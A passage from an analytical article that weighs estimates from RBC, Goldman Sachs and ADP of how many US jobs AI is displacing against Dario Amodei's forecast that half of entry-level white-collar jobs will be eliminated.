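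RAISE US prepares workers for disruption, so it has a reason to find some. Former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb launched it as a $500 million effort with help from Anthropic and OpenAI's foundation, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026). Its backers in the AI industry, however, may not want to be blamed for the disruption.

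Economists at RBC, a Canadian bank, also compared US employment with its pre-pandemic and pre-2022 trends. They found the sharpest divergences in finance, insurance and information services. But they consider it too early to attribute a lasting break to AI, partly because productivity was recently growing at an annual rate of only 0.8 percent, compared with more than 3 percent when computers and the internet spread.

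Slow productivity growth is evidence against AI having replaced a vast number of workers, but it can't rule out that AI is doing the work of 1.5 million people. If it were, the economy would be producing the same output with about 0.9 percent fewer workers. Spread over three and a half years, that would add roughly a quarter of a percentage point to annual productivity growth, which is too little to detect in quarterly figures.

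### Goldman Sachs's monthly estimate

The investment bank Goldman Sachs has tried to estimate AI's own contribution, which the Burning Glass report does not do. *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the bank's estimate on 6 April, seven weeks before Altman spoke.

Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) explains that the bank's economists combined a score for how easily AI can displace workers in an occupation with an International Monetary Fund index of how much AI complements them. For example, customer service representatives and interior designers are both exposed to AI, but designers do less structured work and often have to visit sites, so AI is more likely to help them than replace them. Telephone operators, insurance claims clerks and bill collectors have the highest risk of replacement.

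Goldman Sachs economists estimate that over the past year AI removed about 25,000 jobs a month in occupations where it can replace people and added 9,000 a month in those where it complements them, according to TechRepublic's *AI Is Slashing 16,000 Jobs a Month in the US*. The estimated net loss of 16,000 a month comes to 192,000 over a year and raised the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points. The economists say the losses fall largely on younger, less experienced workers.

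On 29 May, three days after Altman's interview, the bank lowered its net estimate to about 11,000 jobs a month. *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the change mainly to data-centre construction, which was adding about 9,000 jobs a month. If the new estimate includes all of those jobs and the old one included none, the net loss elsewhere rose from 16,000 to 20,000 a month. The gross figure is more relevant to Altman's statement than either net one, because he was talking about entry-level office jobs, which construction work doesn't replace. The net figures make sense for the economy as a whole, where an electrician's new job can be counted against a claims clerk's lost one.

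In July, Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was reducing payroll growth by 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month, according to the Miami Herald. That is too small to see in the national total, which can change by more than that in a routine revision. The same article mentions one that lowered the official job gains for April and May by a combined 74,000.

The estimate depends on comparing occupations, so it can include changes in employment that AI didn't cause. Goldman Sachs itself thinks the true effect was probably smaller than 16,000 jobs a month, because the calculation didn't fully count data-centre hiring or the extra demand for workers from higher productivity and incomes.

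### The pace Amodei's forecast requires

Amodei forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If the 4.5 million exposed early-career jobs stand in for entry-level white-collar work, half is 2.25 million, or 37,500 a month spread evenly over five years. Under a broader definition, if a quarter of the roughly 32 million white-collar jobs in the Burning Glass report are entry-level, half is 4 million, or about 67,000 a month over the same period.

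| Measure | Jobs a month |
|---|---|
| Fall in exposed early-career jobs at ADP's rate, since November 2022 | 12,000 |
| Shortfall in exposed early-career jobs at ADP's rate, same period | 22,000 |
| Shortfall in exposed early-career jobs, ACS, 2022 to 2024 | 4,000 |
| Goldman Sachs, jobs lost to AI at all ages, before gains | 25,000 |
| Goldman Sachs, net loss, April and May estimates | 16,000 and 11,000 |
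| Amodei's forecast over five years, narrow definition | 37,500 |
| Amodei's forecast over five years, broad definition | 67,000 |
| Amodei's forecast over one year, narrow definition | 187,500 |

Every estimate is well below even the slowest version of the forecast, although the rows measure different things and most start before Amodei made the forecast. The ADP gap, which widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, matches the forecast's timing best. Applied to the national base, the widening adds roughly 200,000 missing jobs in eleven months, or 18,000 a month, which is about half the required pace. This calculation assumes that AI caused all of the widening and that the ADP sample represents the country.

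The one-year version of the forecast has clearly failed, but the five-year version could still prove right because the losses need not be spread evenly. If they doubled every year, the first year would account for only one thirty-first of the five-year total, or about 73,000 jobs on the narrow definition. That is about 6,000 a month, less than several of the estimates in the table. Losses would have to reach almost 100,000 a month in the fifth year, and the data so far don't show whether they will.

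Goldman Sachs also expects displacement to accelerate. Briggs estimates that AI could displace about 15 million US workers over a decade, or an average of 125,000 a month, which is five times the bank's gross figure for the past year. In January, Fortune (2026) reported a lower baseline from the bank, in which AI displaces 6 to 7 percent of jobs over the whole period of adoption. That would be around 10 or 11 million jobs, but the bank expected unemployment to rise by only about 1 million people at its peak, because most displaced workers would find other work.

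Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment is much harder to reach than his forecast for entry-level jobs. Even if AI eliminated 4 million entry-level jobs and nobody who lost or missed one found other work, unemployment would rise from 4.2 percent to about 6.6 percent. Going from 4.2 to 10 percent would take almost 10 million more unemployed people, so many experienced workers would have to lose their jobs too.
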